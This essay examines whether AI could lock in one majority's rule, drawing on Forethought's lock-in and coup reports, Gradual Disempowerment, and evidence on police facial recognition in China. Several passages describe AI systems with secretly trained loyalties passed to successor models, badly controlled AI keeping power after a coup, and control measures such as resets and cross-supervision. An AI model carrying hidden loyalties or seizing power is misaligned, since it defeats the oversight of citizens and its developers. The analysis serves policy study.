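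A default alone is therefore very unlikely to make a majority permanent. Ordinary politics changes opinions much more than a mild lean does, and people whose opinions change can still vote. This conclusion is less certain for a country where children learn politics from a single biased AI tutor, because the experiments lasted only weeks.

A shift of a point or two could still win one side the next election in a closely divided country, and perhaps several in a row. The winners would control the police, the courts and the election rules, and could use them to keep power in ways an assistant's answers could not.

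## Could AI enforcement make one majority's rule permanent?

Until now, a party trying to stay in power by force or by rigging the rules has needed many people to carry out its orders, and those people could refuse, change sides, retire or die. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence and let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

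### Why governments have fallen

The argument starts from four things that have ended or changed governments in the past.

| Cause | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | It could help unify the world under one government, which would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China changed most when leaders died, according to the economist Bryan Caplan | AI systems don't age, and spare copies would survive accidents and assassinations |
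| New technology and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A ruling group with enough loyal AI would stay ahead whatever others invented |
| Rebellion from within | Soldiers launch a coup, or stand aside while others do | AI soldiers and officials would stay loyal |

These causes don't matter equally to every government. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators must lose power in other ways. Death matters more to a majority, because young voters replace old ones every year. AI officials that never die would not stop this turnover. A majority that wanted its views to outlast its members would have to persuade younger voters or stop them from voting for something else.

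Foreign countries can also weaken a government without invading it. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Such comparisons would presumably not sway AI officials.

### Storing a majority's wishes

An arrangement can last only if the AI systems that run it keep the same goals. Storing the goals is the easy part. A computer can keep several copies of a record and use the version that most of them agree on. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about 0.001 percent with five. This works only if errors happen independently, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

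Building AI that follows the goal faithfully is harder. Finnveden and colleagues think it is probably possible with enough time and investment, because a government seeking lock-in would need only a fairly simple solution. Its systems would not have to be much smarter than people, and it could ban rival systems that were more capable but less reliable.

Even a loyal AI system might change its goals as it learned about the world. To limit this, the government could regularly reset the system to an earlier, tested version, ask several copies to judge the same question separately, or have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If an argument repeatedly changed the systems' minds, the government could keep it from them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could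 practically eliminate such changes.

The stored goal would also have to specify whose wishes count. Their examples of goals AI could preserve include making future decisions democratically and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. Suppose 55 percent of voters want an official religion today, but only 40 percent want one in 2070. A system that served today's majority would keep the religion, while one that served whichever majority existed at the time would abolish it. Only the first system would make one majority's rule permanent, and by 2070 it would be enforcing a view held by a minority, after many members of the original majority had died.

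### What the argument takes for granted

Finnveden and colleagues defend some of their premises and simply assume others.

| Premise | How they treat it |
|---|---|
| AI can do all the necessary work as well as people can | They assume it |
| A detailed goal can survive unchanged for millions of years | They argue for it and think the case is solid |
| AI can follow that goal without drifting | They argue for it with less confidence |
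| The institution already has uncontested military and economic power | They assume it |
| Somebody will want to build such an institution | They discuss it only briefly |

Of the argument's premises, uncontested power would be the hardest for a national majority to meet. In the argument's scenario, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution. A 55 percent majority in a country of 50 million adults has 27.5 million members, about a third of 1 percent of the world's population.

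If an institution did have that much power, it could probably afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computer chips that could do roughly as much calculation as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, using a human-level AI to watch one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year. These estimates assume that software with human-level judgment exists and runs on that hardware.

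Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such complete surveillance would be necessary. An institution with loyal AI soldiers and officials would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons or escaping its reach. It might not need to censor anybody, because public opinion could no longer threaten it. A locked-in society could therefore look tolerant. Many majorities are reluctant to silence people they dislike, but that would do little to prevent lock-in, because dissenters could speak freely without any chance of changing the government.

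Lock-in could also happen without anyone voting for it. A government might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to extend its security to a few centuries. Each step would look like an ordinary stability measure. But the same methods could preserve good institutions. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government could make revolution impossible and still let people change the system by voting.

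### Promises that nobody can break

Coalitions usually break up because their members can leave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could make some promises impossible to break. Two countries could build the terms of a treaty into their automated armies, or give a third-party "treaty bot" the power to enforce it. The treaty could then last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

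The same method might hold a coalition together inside one country. When farmers and miners shared 100 units of public money equally, the fishers could break up the partnership by offering the farmers more than 50. If the farmers and miners had given control of the payments to an AI system that accepted no further instructions, the farmers could not have taken the fishers' offer. An ordinary law is weaker because a later parliament can repeal it and officials can fail to enforce it.

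Minorities could use binding promises too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. A religious minority might get protections that no later majority could withdraw, but it would have to get them while it still had something to offer in return, such as votes that a coalition needed.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

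The best evidence that AI already strengthens political control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police purchasing records. Police responded to unrest by buying more facial recognition software. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

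It is hard to tell whether facial recognition software reduces unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most of it. A simple comparison could make it look as if the software causes protests. Beraja and colleagues solved this problem with weather records. On days with unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a given prefecture would also have unrest. Local police can't control the weather, so the researchers could test whether conditions that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

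One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

Police forces chose how much AI to buy, so prefectures with a lot of it may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The estimate of a quarter also narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level when the researchers controlled only for local income, but it was significant when they also controlled for population and government revenue. Beraja and colleagues say that China's political stability does not come mainly from AI. Even by their estimate, most of the unrest that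 the weather encouraged still happened.

Police forces that bought facial recognition software hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their recruits took desk jobs. The software therefore replaced some patrol officers, but other officers still had to use its results. This only partly supports the assumption that AI can replace human cooperation, because desk officers can still refuse or leak orders.

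The purchases also helped the technology spread. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI changes surveillance mainly by making it much cheaper and less dependent on labour, and that such surveillance isn't confined to countries with an authoritarian past.

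In a democracy, better control of protests would do little to stop a rival party that could win an election, but it would do much more harm to a persistent minority. Catholics in Northern Ireland could not win a majority in the Stormont parliament, but their marches forced concessions on housing and voting rights.

### When a government stops needing its citizens

Governments also listen to people because they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how states have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators, and how this encouraged rulers to extend schooling and political rights. If AI did most of the work, it would generate much of the tax revenue, and AI police and soldiers could not go on strike.

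Their main comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while giving less attention to everyone else. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway earns a lot from oil and still holds free elections. A country that is already democratic when the money arrives may keep its institutions.

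Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but lose much of their importance. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain what existing law means, and citizens might need an AI of their own to understand the resulting laws. This could happen without anyone plotting it, if each ministry adopted AI because it was cheaper or because a rival country had done so.

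### How a popular government could become a small one

*AI-Enabled Coups* looks at people who would seize power on purpose. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report identifies three ways AI could weaken this protection. AI that openly obeys one leader could replace officials or soldiers. Builders could train hidden loyalties into AI systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

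In one scenario, a head of state with popular support puts all advanced AI development under a single agency and keeps its best systems for his own use. They help his party win landslide elections, and he uses them to watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and nobody can effectively oppose him.

Selective prosecution could be lawful at every step, because governments often have powers they lack the staff to use. Suppose 10,000 donors to the opposition and 10,000 donors to the ruling party have all made small mistakes on their tax returns, and inspectors have time for 200 cases a year. Even if they investigated only the opposition, each opposition donor would face a 2 percent chance of trouble each year. With AI inspectors, the government could pursue all 10,000 opposition donors in a week and leave the ruling party's donors alone.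 Tocqueville thought that majorities in America lacked the tools to be this thorough.

Hidden loyalties are a particular problem for a majority because voters can't inspect a model themselves and have to trust the company that built it and the auditors who tested it. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that once one generation of systems is secretly loyal to someone, that person can use it to build the same loyalty into the next.

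### Rival states and divided computing power

Other countries are an obstacle to any national lock-in because they can invade, impose sanctions, shelter exiles or show people a better way to live. But they often fail to change a government that can control its own people. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 beside a far richer and freer South Korea.

Rivalry also encourages the automation that makes lock-in possible. A government that fears falling behind may replace soldiers with AI before anyone has settled whose orders the AI should follow. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that very rapid progress could give one country extreme dominance over the others. Such dominance would make the premise of uncontested power much less far-fetched.

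To prevent this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. But there are strong pressures toward concentration. Training costs are rising, the first company to automate AI research may pull far ahead, and governments may want one central project for security reasons.

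Spreading computing power among several companies in one country helps guard against any one company's ambitions, but much less against the government, which can order all of them to do the same thing. The government has less control over data centres abroad.

### Machines that might not obey

AI systems may also turn out to be unreliable. An AI police force that misread its orders or pursued its own goals could not enforce a majority's will for long. This makes permanent majority rule less likely, but what replaces it could be worse. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people widely deploy very capable AI without learning to control it, the result will probably be rule by AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

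A reader commenting on Forethought's coup report argues that people who try to seize power would have to trust their AI systems to do it, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. The attempt would therefore give badly controlled AI an opportunity to keep the power.

Smaller failures in AI enforcement would not necessarily protect a minority. Human police make mistakes and disobey, yet regimes that relied on them have lasted a long time. A government that wanted people to be afraid might accept a system that wrongly accused one person in a hundred.

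### Courts and models that refuse

Courts can strike down a law, but they depend on other people to carry out their rulings. If the executive's AI systems put the president's instructions first, a judge's order might have no effect. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests designing military AI to act only with the approval of several senior officials and possibly a judge. That could make courts stronger than they are now, since the police could not quietly ignore a veto. But somebody has to require such a system before a leader has the power to prevent it.

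AI companies can also train their models to refuse, as Anthropic aims to do with the rule in Claude's constitution against helping to concentrate power illegitimately. The rule, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". If this training works, it could restore some of the protection that human refusal has provided. It might even be more effective in one respect, because an officer can turn to another soldier when one refuses, whereas every copy of a model might refuse the same order. However, a way around the rule might also work on every copy.

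Critics doubt how much Claude's constitution, a company's document, can guarantee. Lawfare objects that a state's constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which is not what Anthropic's document sets out to do. thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, because Anthropic will need to correct it as it learns more. That is sensible advice for a new text, but it also means that the rule against helping with power grabs lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it.

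A lawful majority is an even harder case. Suppose a parliament elected by 55 percent of voters bans rallies near public buildings, where only the opposition holds them. An AI system that followed the law would enforce the ban. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI systems obey the law, which would help against a general who wanted to overthrow parliament but not against parliament itself. It also recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests. That rule fits the case better, but someone would have to decide that the ban was partisan, and the majority would deny it.

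If a model refused, a government could also buy another or retrain a downloadable one. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but thinks they would still help because many leaders seize power only when they see an easy opportunity. It also argues that governments can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on their own. But a government that is a large customer can bargain for looser terms.

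### Would the majority still be in charge?

Facial recognition and AI police would work as well for a government with 6 percent support as for one with 60 percent. Majority support matters most while the systems are being set up, when a popular government can pass the necessary laws, pay for the systems and replace the officials who object, and courts may hesitate to stop it. Once the systems are working, the government needs the majority much less.

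Suppose a ruler controls 100 units of public money in a country of 100 people. If the ruler needs 55 of them as voters, taxpayers and police, and each expects 1.5 units, their support costs 82.5 units and leaves 17.5 to spend freely. If AI does most of these people's work and the ruler needs only five of them, the ruler can pay each of the five 4 units and keep 80. The five are better off, but the other 50 former supporters lose their 1.5 units each.

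Automating the security forces could remove more protection from the majority than from the minority. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its security forces, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Where most police and soldiers come from the majority, this restraint protects the majority most. A minority that the police already distrust has little of this protection to lose.

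A majority could avoid this by automating only part of the state and keeping control of the rest through elections. People would have to keep counting the votes, and whoever commanded the AI police would have to step down after losing. A stable religious or ethnic majority might manage this for a long time, because it would win fair elections anyway and would need AI only to contain protests by people who always lost. In a sovereign state, unlike in Northern Ireland, no higher government could overrule it. But its rule would still depend on its voters' children voting as their parents had.
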